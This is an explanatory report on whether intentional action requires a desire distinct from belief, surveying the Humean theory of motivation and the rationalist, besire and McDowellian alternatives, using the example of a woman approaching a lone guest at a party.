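# Do reasons for acting need a separate desire, or can beliefs be enough?

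## What the question is, and the terms it uses

The Humean theory of motivation, a view in the philosophy of action, is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who argued that reasoning by itself never moves anyone to act. In its modern form, the theory is that every intentional action needs a desire as well as a belief, and that the desire is distinct from the agent's beliefs and does not come from them alone. Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs, or some ways of understanding a situation, can move a person without any such desire.

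Much of the interest in this question comes from ethics. Many philosophers want to say that moral judgments are beliefs, and that they have some power of their own to motivate the people who make them. If it is also true that no belief has that power, nothing can be a moral judgment in this sense. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, takes this puzzle from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) and concludes that at least one of the three claims must be given up.

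Suppose Joan notices a shy guest standing alone by the bookcase at a party, and goes over to talk to him. Asked later why she did, she may well answer, "He was on his own." Her answer describes his situation and doesn't mention her own wishes. It might be the whole explanation, if seeing that he was alone was enough to move her. Or it might explain what she did only because the listener assumes she wanted him to be at ease. Another woman may notice the same man and stay where she is. A Humean will say that Joan has a desire the other woman lacks, while some anti-Humeans will say that Joan has understood the man's position in a way the other woman has not.

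### Hume's claim and Davidson's "primary reason"

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration, as in mathematics, deals with relations between ideas, and people use it only for some further purpose, as when a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Reasoning from experience shows what causes what, but learning that one thing causes another will not move a person who cares about neither. Hume thought the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. At the party, Joan may know from experience that a few minutes' conversation would make the guest more comfortable, but if she doesn't care about his comfort, knowing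 this will not move her to talk to him.

This led Hume to his best-known sentence, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He used "passion" for a wide class of states that includes emotions and desires. On his account, a passion is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be true or false, and it is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not work. He also allowed for calm passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which people know more by their effects than by any feeling and so easily mistake for reason. Joan therefore need not feel any noticeable emotion as she crosses the room. This report uses "desire" just as broadly, for any state of being in favour of something that can move an agent to bring it about, whether or not the agent feels it. A belief is a state that represents how things are and that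 ought to change when the evidence does.

How far Hume himself was a Humean is less clear than the label suggests. He wrote that aversion or propensity arises from the "prospect" of pain or pleasure, and a prospect seems much like a belief about the future. In a later restatement, he wrote that reason, in the strict sense of judging truth and falsehood, influences the will only so far as it "touches some passion or affection", which leaves open what "touches" means here. Sandis concludes in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* that Hume cannot take a side in the present-day debates. The modern theory can be assessed without settling what Hume meant.

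Most philosophers now start from Donald Davidson's version, in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson held that a person who acts for a reason has what he called a primary reason. By his definition, which Esterhazy (2013) quotes in *Reasons for Action*, this consists of a "pro-attitude" towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under a certain description, has that property. Joan has a pro-attitude towards actions that put the guest at ease, and she believes that going over to talk is such an action. Davidson used "pro-attitude" very broadly, to include wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions and public or private goals, so far as someone can have them as attitudes towards actions of a certain kind.

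The phrase "under a certain description" matters because a person can do several things with one movement. Speaks (2004), in his notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally and alerts the burglar unintentionally, and the difference is very hard to explain without mentioning what he wanted and what he knew. Similarly, if Joan unknowingly steps into a waiter's path on her way to the bookcase, she walks to the bookcase intentionally but steps into the waiter's path unintentionally.

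Davidson added that the primary reason has to cause the action. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. Joan might want the guest to be at ease and also want the host to see her being kind. Both wishes fit what she does, but perhaps she acted on only one of them. Davidson saw no good way to explain what makes that wish the one she acted on, except that it caused her action. Causation alone is not quite enough, though. He later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip fails. The want and the belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. So the want and the belief must cause the action in the right way, and it is hard to say what the right way is.

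### Two claims under one name

"Humean" covers two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that nobody acts intentionally without a desire. The second is that desires and beliefs are distinct states, so that either can exist without the other, and that beliefs alone do not produce desires. Joan might want the guest to be at ease every time she does something like this, which would make the first claim true of her. The second would still be false if her desire came directly from seeing that he was alone.

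Sinhababu builds both claims into his version. He holds that a desire is necessary for action, that no mental state besides a desire and a belief about means is necessary, and that reasoning can change what a person desires only if some desire was already among the premises. He notes that Smith's formulation has no such condition on reasoning, and objects that without it "reason seems to be passion's master rather than its slave". Their disagreement is partly about which views should be called Humean. In this report, a Humean accepts both claims, and anyone who thinks that a belief can generate a wholly new desire is an anti-Humean, even though some philosophers who think this would call themselves Humeans.

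Holton (2009) points out in the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it, and the Humean theory is true but empty. One remedy is to define desire more narrowly, so that it becomes possible to look for a desire and not find one. Sinhababu does this by adding that a desire brings pleasure when its object seems likelier and draws attention to things the agent associates with that object. Another remedy is to keep the wide sense and focus on the claim that desires are distinct from beliefs and do not come from beliefs alone. In the wide sense, hardly anyone will deny that Joan wanted to go over. The dispute is about whether her wanting is something more than how she understood the guest's situation and, if so, where it came from.

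### Four accounts of what happened at the party

The Humean account is the one already given. Joan believed that the guest was alone and that talking would help, and she also wanted him to be at ease, or perhaps wanted more generally that people around her not suffer. On this account, she would have stayed where she was without that desire, even if all her beliefs had been the same. The desire may have come from her upbringing or temperament, and beliefs may have directed it towards this particular man, but beliefs alone did not create it.

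A rationalist may agree that Joan had a distinct desire when she set off, but hold that it came from her judgment that she ought to go over. Thomas Nagel calls a desire with this kind of origin a "motivated desire". In the PhilPapers summary's example, a person believes that she has a moral obligation to give $200 to Oxfam and comes to want to give it because of that belief, with no earlier desire to do whatever morality requires. Smith's position in *The Moral Problem* is similar in that belief and desire are separate states and the belief comes first. As Holton reports it, to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to do it if one were fully rational, and rational agents come to desire what they judge they would desire.

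Others think that Joan's conception of the situation was enough to move her. An agent's conception of a situation is how she understands it, including which features stand out as calling for action. On this view, Joan saw the guest as somebody who needed company, rather than neutrally noting where people were in the room and then consulting her wishes. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell wrote that one way to state a kind person's reason for acting kindly is that the situation requires it. It may be true to say afterwards that Joan wanted the guest to be at ease, but on this account that redescribes her being moved rather than identifying a separate desire that helped move her.

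One can also accept that a desire moved Joan but deny that it was distinct from a belief. On this view, the desire was itself a belief, for instance the belief that she ought to keep the guest company. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire". Whether there could be one depends largely on "direction of fit", the contrast between states that should change to match the world and states that dispose an agent to change the world to match them. This account differs only slightly from McDowell's, and with a wide enough sense of "desire" there may be no difference. But a defender of besires says that a desire moved Joan and identifies it, whereas somebody who appeals to the conception alone sees no need to list a desire among the things that moved her.

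### Reasons that move people and reasons that favour actions

All four accounts are about motivating reasons, the reasons for which somebody acted. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent responds to it. The same consideration can be both. If the guest really is lonely, his loneliness both favours Joan's going over and is what she acts on. But a motivating reason need not be a normative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but she is faithful, so it does not count in favour of the killing, even if real infidelity could. The fact that he *believes* her unfaithful explains the killing to us, although it is not what he has in mind as he deliberates. Similarly,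 if the guest has slipped away from the crowd on purpose and is enjoying the quiet, his supposed loneliness still motivates Joan to go over, but it is not a normative reason for her to do so.

People often confuse the question of whether normative reasons depend on desires with the question about motivation. On a simple desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone to act when it helps to explain why acting would achieve something she desires. For example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because Ronnie wants to dance. On a value-based account, the reason depends instead on acting achieving something good. Either account is compatible with the Humean theory of motivation. A philosopher may think that the guest's loneliness is a reason for Joan to go over, whatever she wants, and also think that she will not go over unless she wants something.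 Holton makes the converse point that even if every normative reason depends on a desire, a person can have such a reason without a corresponding motive, because she has not realised that the act would satisfy her desire.

### Reasons as states of mind and reasons as facts

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. For Davidson it is a pair of mental states, and the general view that reasons are mental states is called psychologism. Its opponents reply that Joan, deciding what to do, thinks about the guest and not about her own beliefs. Esterhazy sets out an early argument of this kind by Joseph Raz, who holds that reasons are there to guide people and that facts should guide them, although a fact can do so only once they believe it. Jonathan Dancy similarly argues that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so whatever motivates an action must be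 the kind of thing that could favour it, which a state of believing is not. Maria Alvarez also argues that reasons for acting are facts. Othello is a difficult case for all of them, since there is no fact of Desdemona's infidelity for him to respond to. Some say that he had only an apparent reason; others say that reasons are propositions, true or false, and that his was a false one. In 2013 Esterhazy called psychologism arguably the most commonly held theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2024, describes it as a minority view.

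The claim that a reason can be "constituted by beliefs" therefore depends on what the speaker takes reasons to be. If the speaker takes them to be mental states, the claim means that Joan's beliefs moved her without a separate desire. That is an anti-Humean claim, and Davidson denied it. If the speaker takes reasons to be facts, the claim is either false, because Joan's reason was that the guest was alone and not any belief of hers, or a loose way of saying that she acted on something she believed. A Humean can accept that she did so, and that her reason was a fact about the guest and not about her desires, while holding that she needed a desire to respond to that fact. So an argument that reasons are facts does not by itself refute the Humean theory. The two sides disagree about what has to be true of Joan's mind for the guest's being alone to move her.

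### What different kinds of evidence could establish

Some Humeans regard their theory as a conceptual truth, meaning that nothing would count as an intentional action without a desire behind it. If they are right, no experiment could refute the theory, and only philosophical argument is relevant. Sinhababu claims more modestly that the theory is true of every action human beings are psychologically capable of, and he allows that other possible agents might work differently. What people feel, notice and do is therefore evidence for or against his claim. Philosophical argument is still needed to establish how a belief that motivates by itself would differ from a belief accompanied by a desire, because otherwise no one could tell which of the two an experiment had found.

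Decision theorists represent degrees of belief and degrees of desire as numbers, with rules for how the numbers change as the agent learns. This lets them prove whether a strict link between desiring something and believing it good could still hold after the agent gets new information. Such a proof applies to ideally rational agents who satisfy its assumptions, and it doesn't establish that Joan is one of them.

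Economists have relied on choices more than any other evidence, on the principle that people reveal their preferences by what they do. But Joan's choice to cross the room is explained equally well if she wants to comfort the guest and believes he is unhappy, or if she wants to escape a bore and believes the guest will be better company. An observer who sees more of her choices can rule out some of these pairs of desire and belief, but how many will always remain is partly a mathematical question.

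Experimenters and clinicians can look for cases in which belief or motivation changes without the other, such as a patient who still judges as before but no longer acts, or an animal that starts to pursue something before it has learnt anything new about it. Such a case would be good evidence that the two are separable in that brain, but it would not rule out that a belief can motivate on its own in other cases. *Humean Moral Motivation* uses animals in a less direct argument, starting from altruism in non-human primates. It argues that, since we share ancestors with them, we should prefer an account on which human motives could have grown out of simpler ones like theirs, and that the Humean theory is such an account. This argument gives a reason to think the theory more likely, but it does not test the theory.

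A computational model can show that a kind of agent is possible. If somebody builds a working agent with no separate store of goals, then an agent can work that way, though people may not. In a trained AI system, whatever plays the role of beliefs and goals comes from training rather than a designer's plan. Researchers can look inside the system, change one part and see whether the rest stays the same. But if they call something in the system its goal, and say that it stayed fixed while the system's beliefs changed, they may already be assuming the separation they were looking for.

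## Arguments that action needs a separate desire

Michael Smith is the most prominent present-day defender of the Humean theory, but Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that even Smith has called it a dogma. Smith tried to argue for the theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and much of the later debate has been about whether his argument works.

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
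2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire, though the reason can also include a belief about means. On this analysis, Joan's reason for crossing the room included the goal that the shy guest should have company. Her belief that he was alone could not have been that goal, because finding that he wasn't alone would have given her grounds to give up the belief, whereas finding that he had no company gave her grounds to act.

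### Does acting for a reason take a goal?

The premise about goals seems hard to deny, because when we give someone's reason for an action, we usually say what she was aiming at. But some intentional actions look aimless. A man who kicks a door in anger may not be trying to achieve anything. A Humean can reply that his goal was simply to kick the door. This reply protects the premise, but it implies that people have a "goal" whenever they act intentionally, so the premise gives less support to the idea that a further state lies behind the action.

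Joan's own explanation, "He was on his own", mentions no goal either. In *How moral knowledge motivates*, Proctor (2010) denies that the Humean theory is common sense and thinks there is no good argument for it. But if someone had asked Joan what she hoped to do for the guest, she would have had an answer. Most anti-Humeans can agree that she had a goal, but they disagree with Smith about what it is to have one.

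### Direction of fit

The contrast between the two directions of fit goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list doesn't match what he buys, the mistake is in his shopping, and if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list.

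Smith replaced this talk of mistakes with a description of what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that *p* tends to lapse when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to persist despite that perception, and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. If Joan had seen the guest in a group earlier and believed he still had company, seeing him alone by the bookcase would normally have ended that belief. If she wanted him to have company, the same sight would have left her desire in place and disposed her to go and talk to him.

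Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that it isn't clear what Smith can mean by a perception. If perceiving that the guest is alone includes believing it, Smith has used the notion of belief to explain what a belief is. If a perception is only an appearance, the account gives wrong results. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead, but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Adding that the driver must take the appearance as evidence doesn't help, since taking something as evidence is itself a belief.

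Sobel and Copp also give counterexamples to Smith's test. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and remains sure even when he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could shake him. Sue, a fair-weather fan, wants the 49ers to do well but stops wanting this when they start doing badly. By Smith's test, Fred's and Jim's beliefs would seem to be desires and Sue's desire a belief, which is absurd.

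Smith can answer some of this. He speaks only of tendencies, and Fred's belief may tend to lapse even though his stubbornness keeps it in place. This reply is harder to make about Jim. In 1992, Lloyd Humberstone thought the worry about circularity was misplaced, because Smith was not offering an analysis of belief. Perhaps Smith needs only a true generalisation about how beliefs and desires differ, but it must be a strict one, on which no belief could ever serve as a goal. Sobel and Copp think that beliefs and desires differ in many broad ways, such as the inferences they take part in, and that no single contrast sums these up. If they are right, most beliefs may be unable to serve as goals, but nothing yet rules out an exception.

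Humberstone instead explained direction of fit in terms of background intentions. Roughly, someone who believes *p* intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires *p* intends that *p* should come about. Alex Gregory, in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), argues that this account has a problem similar to Smith's, and that the two directions differ normatively, in reasons rather than tendencies. Sobel and Copp doubt that any normative account will work. They argue that beliefs ought to track the truth because of the kind of state they are, so the "ought" can't be what makes them that kind of state.

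In 2014, Kim Frost questioned whether there is one relation of "fitting" that runs in two directions. A belief that doesn't match the world is faulty, but the world isn't faulty for failing to match a desire, and it "should" change only in a figurative sense. The world that Joan's desire concerns also includes her own action of going over, so it isn't simply something outside her. This is a good objection to the picture of two symmetrical directions, but Smith could drop the picture and keep his claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do.

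Avery Archer proposed in 2015 that beliefs and desires differ in their role in inference. Beliefs have the features a state needs to take part in a classically valid argument, desires lack them, and no state can both have and lack them. This would separate beliefs from desires as strictly as a Humean could want. But a state that can serve as a premise isn't obviously prevented from also moving someone to act. Smith needs a notion of fit that explains both why having a goal takes a world-changing state and why no belief could be such a state. His notion of dispositions helps explain the first and Archer's notion of inference helps explain the second, but it isn't clear that any single notion explains both.

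Humeans often assume that desires can motivate because of some feature that every desire must have, such as its direction of fit. Arruda (2019), in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, argues that this assumption faces apparent counterexamples, and that the natural replies concede that desires have the feature only contingently. If she is right, Humeans can't rule out motivating beliefs just by pointing to what desires essentially are.

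### Could one state be both?

The philosopher J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire". The simplest argument for besires is that some moral judgments seem to be beliefs, because people take them to be true and revise them in response to evidence, but also seem to move people by themselves. Philosophers have suggested that hunger, thirst and hope may be besires too, and Danielle Bromwich has argued that all beliefs are.

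Smith thought that the idea of a besire, taken literally, was incoherent. Because it is a belief, a besire that *p* would tend to lapse when the person perceives that not-*p*, but because it is also a desire, it would tend to persist, and no state can tend to do both.

In 2010, Bromwich replied that one state can have both tendencies without contradiction, because they need not concern the same content. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong will give up the belief if she finds a decisive reason to think it false. While she holds it, it disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Similarly, Joan's state may be belief-like towards "I ought to go over" and desire-like towards "I go over". She will stop thinking that she ought to go if she sees that the guest is enjoying the quiet, but if she sees only that she is still standing by the drinks table, she will keep thinking it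 and start walking.

Bromwich's reply shows that besires are coherent on Smith's own account of fit, but it doesn't show that anyone has one. A Humean can say that Joan has a belief about what she ought to do and a desire to do it, and that the two usually occur together in kind people. The main reason for counting two states is that a person seems able to have one without the other. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, finds it fairly intuitive that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently because they want different things. The other woman at the party may agree that she ought to go over but not be inclined to. If so, the belief that one ought to go over is not always a besire.

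Joan's state might still be a besire. A defender of besires can say that the other woman has an ordinary belief with the same content, or that she has not understood the guest's position as Joan has. The intuition about two people with the same beliefs will not persuade anyone who doubts that their beliefs are the same. Joan's behavior at the party will not settle the question either, since she would act the same way whether she had one state with two roles or two states that always occur together.

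Smith's premises about goals support only the claim that action needs a desire. They could still be true if besires exist, because a besire is a desire as well as a belief. To show that the desire needed for action is not also a belief, Smith needs the further claim that no state can have both directions of fit, and Bromwich's reply weakens his case for that claim.

### A desire that comes from a belief

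Even if Joan's desire was a separate state, her beliefs may have produced it. Smith accepts this possibility in *Reason and Desire* (1988). He considers a principle of the kind Nagel defends: if someone wants a thing, and you can help bring it about by acting in a certain way, you ought to want to act in that way. Suppose reason requires this, and Joan believes that the guest wants company and that she can provide it. If she is rational, these beliefs will make her want to go over, even if she had no earlier desire to help people.

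Smith denies only that the beliefs would *motivate* the desire, which is what Nagel's phrase "motivated desire" suggests. He compares the case to that of a person who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, and so comes to believe *q*. Her first two beliefs explain the new one, but they are not her motives for it. In ordinary speech, a motivated belief is one held because the person wants it to be true, as in wishful thinking. A motive has to include a goal, and beliefs don't. So Joan's beliefs could rationally explain her desire, and the desire could then motivate her to act.

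This is a large concession, because two people can agree with everything in Smith's argument and still disagree about whether Joan's understanding of the situation was enough to get her across the room. One could say that it produced her desire, and the other that she only used it to satisfy a desire she already had. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), published in the same year as Smith's paper, that Smith had not brought out the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour. The argument is neutral at least on the origin of desires, because it supports the claim that action needs a desire but not the claim that beliefs alone never produce one.

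### Platts's dilemma

In *Ways of Meaning* (1979), Mark Platts raised a problem about what Humeans mean by "desire". If they mean something people feel, such as a craving or a yearning, the theory seems false, since people do many things, like filling in a tax return, without any such feeling. If they mean whatever state moves a person to act, the theory is true but empty, as Holton pointed out.

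Smith's account of dispositions was meant to avoid both problems. Joan can be disposed to see that the guest has company without feeling anything in particular. And if such a disposition cannot also be a belief, it is not true by definition that every action comes from one. But this answer depends on the account of fit behind it. Hopes and wishes are also states that the world must fit, and Smith deals with them by restating the theory in terms of Davidson's broader "pro-attitudes". If he then counts everything that gets people to act as a pro-attitude, the theory becomes true by definition, and so empty.

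Humeans run a similar risk when they answer counterexamples. Some people with depression report that they strongly want to do things but have no motivation to do them. That combination would be impossible if desiring something always disposed a person to act. A Humean can answer that these people do have some motivation, but too little to notice. That may be true, but if Humeans can assume an unnoticed motivation whenever somebody reports none, and an unnoticed desire whenever somebody seems to act without one, no report could count against the theory.

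### Sinhababu's marks of desire

In his 2009 paper, Sinhababu lists five features of desire. They include its effects on pleasure and attention, which make his notion of desire narrow. He developed the theory further in his book *Humean Nature* (2017).

A desire motivates a person to do what she thinks will satisfy it. The motivation is stronger when the desire is stronger and when success seems more likely. She feels pleasure when the desire's object comes to seem more likely or when she imagines it vividly, and displeasure when it comes to seem less likely. The desire also draws her attention to things she associates with its object, as when a hungry person walks into a kitchen and looks at the coconut cream pie, not the grain of the table. Desire comes in two "flavours", positive desire, which brings delight at the prospect of getting what one wants and disappointment at losing it, and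 aversion, which brings relief or anxiety. Vivid images of its object intensify a desire. In the dissertation, Sinhababu says that desires necessarily have the effects on motivation and pleasure, but the other features are contingent.

These features give Sinhababu an answer to Platts. Like Hume's calm passions, a desire can move Joan without any yearning, but having one involves more than being moved to act. If Joan wants the guest to be at ease, she should tend to be pleased when he starts to smile and to notice if he looks at the door. If she spent twenty minutes with him without either tendency, it would be hard for Sinhababu to say that she wanted him to be at ease. He accepts that the absence of the feelings his theory predicts would be a reason to reject it.

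Sinhababu uses these features to explain cases that other philosophers offer as counterexamples, such as acting from a feeling of obligation. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow. As he sits down to grade them, friends come by on their way to a party. He stays and grades, and says that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. The philosopher John Searle thinks that Humeans blur this distinction. Humeans could reply that the teacher had a stronger desire to keep his promise, but this would explain only why he stayed, not why staying felt so different from wanting to go.

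Sinhababu describes two ways the evening might go. In one, the teacher is tempted. The party seems exciting and missing it seems dreary. He expects only mild satisfaction from handing back the papers, but he dreads facing his students without them. Sinhababu points out that dread goes with aversion. The teacher stays at his desk because he is averse to breaking his obligations, not because he has a positive desire to fulfil them, which is why his motivation to stay feels unlike his desire to go to the party.

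In the other version, the teacher never seriously considers leaving. He feels more intensely about missing the party than about the grading, yet he easily chooses to keep grading. Sinhababu explains this by how vividly the teacher imagines breaking his word. "Obligation" is an abstract idea that brings few images to mind, and a reliable person has little cause to picture himself breaking a promise, so his aversion to doing so can be strong but calm. Sinhababu compares an offer of $100 to his family if he will jump from a fourth-storey window. He would refuse without imagining the fall, and so without much feeling. If a billionaire instead offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders, he would have to consider it seriously, and then he would picture the fall and be terrified. The same aversion to dying would decide both cases, but he would feel it violently only in the second.

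This explains the teacher's feelings well and makes it likely that he has an aversion. But a rationalist can agree and add that the aversion came from his belief that he ought to keep his promise. The dread would then feel the same. Sinhababu answers that his explanation is simpler. Both sides already need aversions to explain other behavior, such as why a person surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. If aversions also explain the feeling of obligation, there is no need for a second kind of motivation that comes from moral belief.

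The strength of the argument from simplicity depends on what one counts. The Humean posits fewer kinds of motivational process, but has to assume that everyone who acts from obligation already had a suitable desire or aversion, even if there is no other sign of it. The rationalist adds one process, but it is not entirely unfamiliar, since reasoning already produces new beliefs from old ones. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) notes that the argument from simplicity has received little scrutiny, and finds a number of problems with it. Sinhababu's list of features substantially supports the claim that people act on desires, but the claim that beliefs alone never produce those desires has weaker support, because it rests mainly on simplicity.

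### Wanting an end and taking the means

Rationalists have also argued that desire alone cannot explain even the most ordinary actions. Suppose a thirsty man puts coins in a vending machine to get a soda. Nagel asks how thirst, which is a desire to drink, could move him to put coins in a slot. Christine Korsgaard adds that we can imagine a being who works out the means to her ends but isn't moved to take them. On their view, people are moved because they recognise that it would be irrational to want an end and do nothing about the means. If so, some of the man's motivation comes from reason, and moral motivation might too.

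Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that nothing extra is needed to get from wanting an end to being motivated towards the means. Suppose a woman wants her children to be happy. Their being happy is not an action, so if wanting it involves being motivated, she must be motivated towards *making it so* that they are happy. But believing that something is a means to an end is just believing that it is part of making the end so, or helps to do that. Anyone who wants an end is therefore already motivated towards whatever she believes to be the means. The vending machine seemed puzzling because "putting coins in a slot" is a poor description of what the man is doing. If asked, he would probably say he was getting a drink.

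People often want things and do nothing about them. Finlay thinks their motivation in these cases consists of mental activity. His example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife all his life and never acts on the desire. When Jason considers a job abroad, he may briefly count the separation from her as a reason against it, even if he is then ashamed of the thought. Weighing the job this way helps, in a small way, to keep what he desires within reach, so Finlay counts it as part of desiring her.

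Smith disagrees with Finlay here, although both defend the view that action needs desire. In *Reason and Desire*, Smith imagines someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy that painting. Smith thinks such a man is possible but irrational, because he breaks a rule of practical reason. Finlay would have to say that the man is at least slightly drawn to buying the painting, or that he isn't actively wanting a Picasso at that moment. This is less convincing if the man is merely tired or distracted. Finlay also counts even a fleeting thought as motivation, so it is hard to say what would count as wanting the end without any motivation towards the means.

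Finlay also assumes that desiring something essentially involves being motivated towards it. He argues that Nagel and Korsgaard share this assumption, so his reply works against them, but he accepts that his explanation fails if the assumption is false. His paper answers one objection to the claim that every action comes from a desire, and he does not say that it proves the claim. If he is right, beliefs about means direct motivation that already exists, and no rule of reason has to add any. Once Joan wanted the guest to be at ease, believing that a conversation would help was enough to send her across the room. But Finlay's argument assumes that she already had that end, and does not rule out that she could have acquired it just by understanding that the guest was alone.

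## Arguments that a conception of the situation can be enough

If Joan can acquire an end just by understanding that the guest is alone, the Humean theory is false. Philosophers who think this happens disagree about how much of the rest of the theory to reject. Thomas Nagel accepts that people have a desire whenever they act, but he denies that their motivation must start with that desire. Others hold that the desire is just the state of being moved to act, or that it is a kind of belief.

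### Nagel on prudence

Nagel's main example in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) is prudence. Philippa Foot, who accepted his argument, gives a simple case in which a man who isn't hungry goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. We would naturally say that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow. Nagel would agree, but he thinks this follows from the fact that the man went shopping for that reason, and adds nothing to the explanation of what moved him.

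If the shopper's desire is motivated, unlike hunger, which simply comes over a person, then whatever explains his shopping also explains his desire. According to Nagel, the man shops, and wants to, because he believes he will have a reason to eat tomorrow and regards tomorrow as just as much a part of his life as today. Someone who sees himself this way will treat a future reason as a reason to prepare now. His belief about the future then produces the desire, so the desire's presence doesn't show that it was the source of his motivation.

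In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden objects to one step in this argument. Nagel says the desire is only a logically necessary condition of the man's being moved, and concludes that it need not have contributed anything. Pigden compares the desire to a son's parents. It follows from the meaning of "son" that a son has, or has had, parents, but they still helped to cause his existence. Similarly, a desire can follow logically from the description of an action and also be one of the action's causes.

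Pigden's audience at Reading in 2006 suggested that Nagel had been trying to prove something weaker. Perhaps he only wanted to stop Humeans from arguing that a desire must always be a cause of action because we always attribute a desire to anyone who acts. Pigden replies that this would leave the anti-Humean claim unproven. He points out that pigs can't fly, even though nothing in the concept of a pig rules it out. Logically, this seems right to me, because Nagel's argument removes one reason for being a Humean but doesn't show that the shopper's belief produced his desire.

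A Humean can say that the man has always wanted his future to go well, and that his belief about tomorrow only directed this desire towards the shops. Nagel objects that present desires about the future can be silly. He imagines someone with a short-lived desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow. If present desires about the future are what make it reasonable to prepare, getting the persimmon seems reasonable too, but Nagel thinks it is clearly irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that a Humean can account for both prudence and conduct like this. But this dispute is about what a person has reason to do. A Humean about motivation can agree that getting the persimmon is irrational and still predict that someone who wants it will be moved to get it.

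Pigden thinks that to desire something is to have a complex disposition to do whatever one believes will lead to it and to want obstacles out of the way. By this standard the shopper probably has a desire, since he would borrow food from a neighbour if the shops were shut. But his belief that he will need to eat could have given him the whole disposition. The remaining dispute is whether beliefs ever do this without depending on an earlier desire.

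Friedrich (2013), in *Belief and Motivation*, argues that beliefs can be enough. Rationality, he says, requires people to be motivated to do what they believe they have most reason to do. Such a belief can lead someone to meet this requirement through her capacity for rational agency. A Humean may suspect that this capacity is just a desire to act rationally, but we don't normally suppose that drawing a conclusion from one's beliefs also takes a desire to reason well. If a capacity is enough to take someone from beliefs to a new belief, Humeans need to explain why a capacity couldn't take her from a belief to a new desire. Sinhababu's appeal to simplicity counts against Friedrich's view but doesn't refute it.

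Michael Huemer defends a related position in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He distinguishes appetites and emotions from prudence and from the recognition of impartial reasons, all of which he thinks can motivate. If a Humean calls all of these desires, Huemer can accept the label but deny that it settles whether moral beliefs can motivate by themselves. His distinctions match how people describe their own motives, but those descriptions don't show whether recognising a reason can move someone without a separate desire.

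### McDowell on the whole of a kind person's reason

In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), McDowell accepted Nagel's argument and took it further. Bakhurst explains the resulting view in *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022). On this view, an agent's grasp of the world can be enough to move her, and her desire is "consequential", meaning that we credit her with it because she was moved. If Joan hurts someone's feelings, for example, his embarrassment is a reason for her to apologise, and seeing this can move her to do so.

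In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues from the nature of kindness that a conception of the situation can be enough, without a separate desire. If Joan had gone over to the guest only to improve her reputation, her action would not have shown kindness. He therefore argues that her whole reason must be that the situation required her to go, and that her sensitivity to such requirements explains what she did.

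This argument seems too quick, because a desire for the guest to be at ease isn't an ulterior motive like wanting a good reputation. McDowell partly accepts this. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. He agrees that we can explain this by her concern for her friends and her awareness that this friend needs comforting. But the same explanation would fit someone who comforted her friend while thinking she ought to be doing something else. The explanation leaves out that the kind person saw her friend's trouble, and not the pleasure of the party, as what mattered. McDowell calls this seeing a fact as salient.

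A Humean will want to divide this into an awareness of the fact and some further desire, but McDowell asks which desire that could be. It can't just be concern for friends, because that was already part of the explanation. It might be the person's whole conception of how to live, and McDowell accepts that this is a state of wanting as well as of understanding. But he thinks no set of rules could capture it. However subtle the rules were, following them mechanically would sooner or later give an answer that struck her as wrong. We can understand her conception only by understanding how she sees particular situations, so it can't be a separate component added to a neutral awareness of the facts.

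McDowell therefore accepts that a kind person wants something when she acts, but he thinks her wanting and her understanding are inseparable. This puts him close to the defenders of besires.

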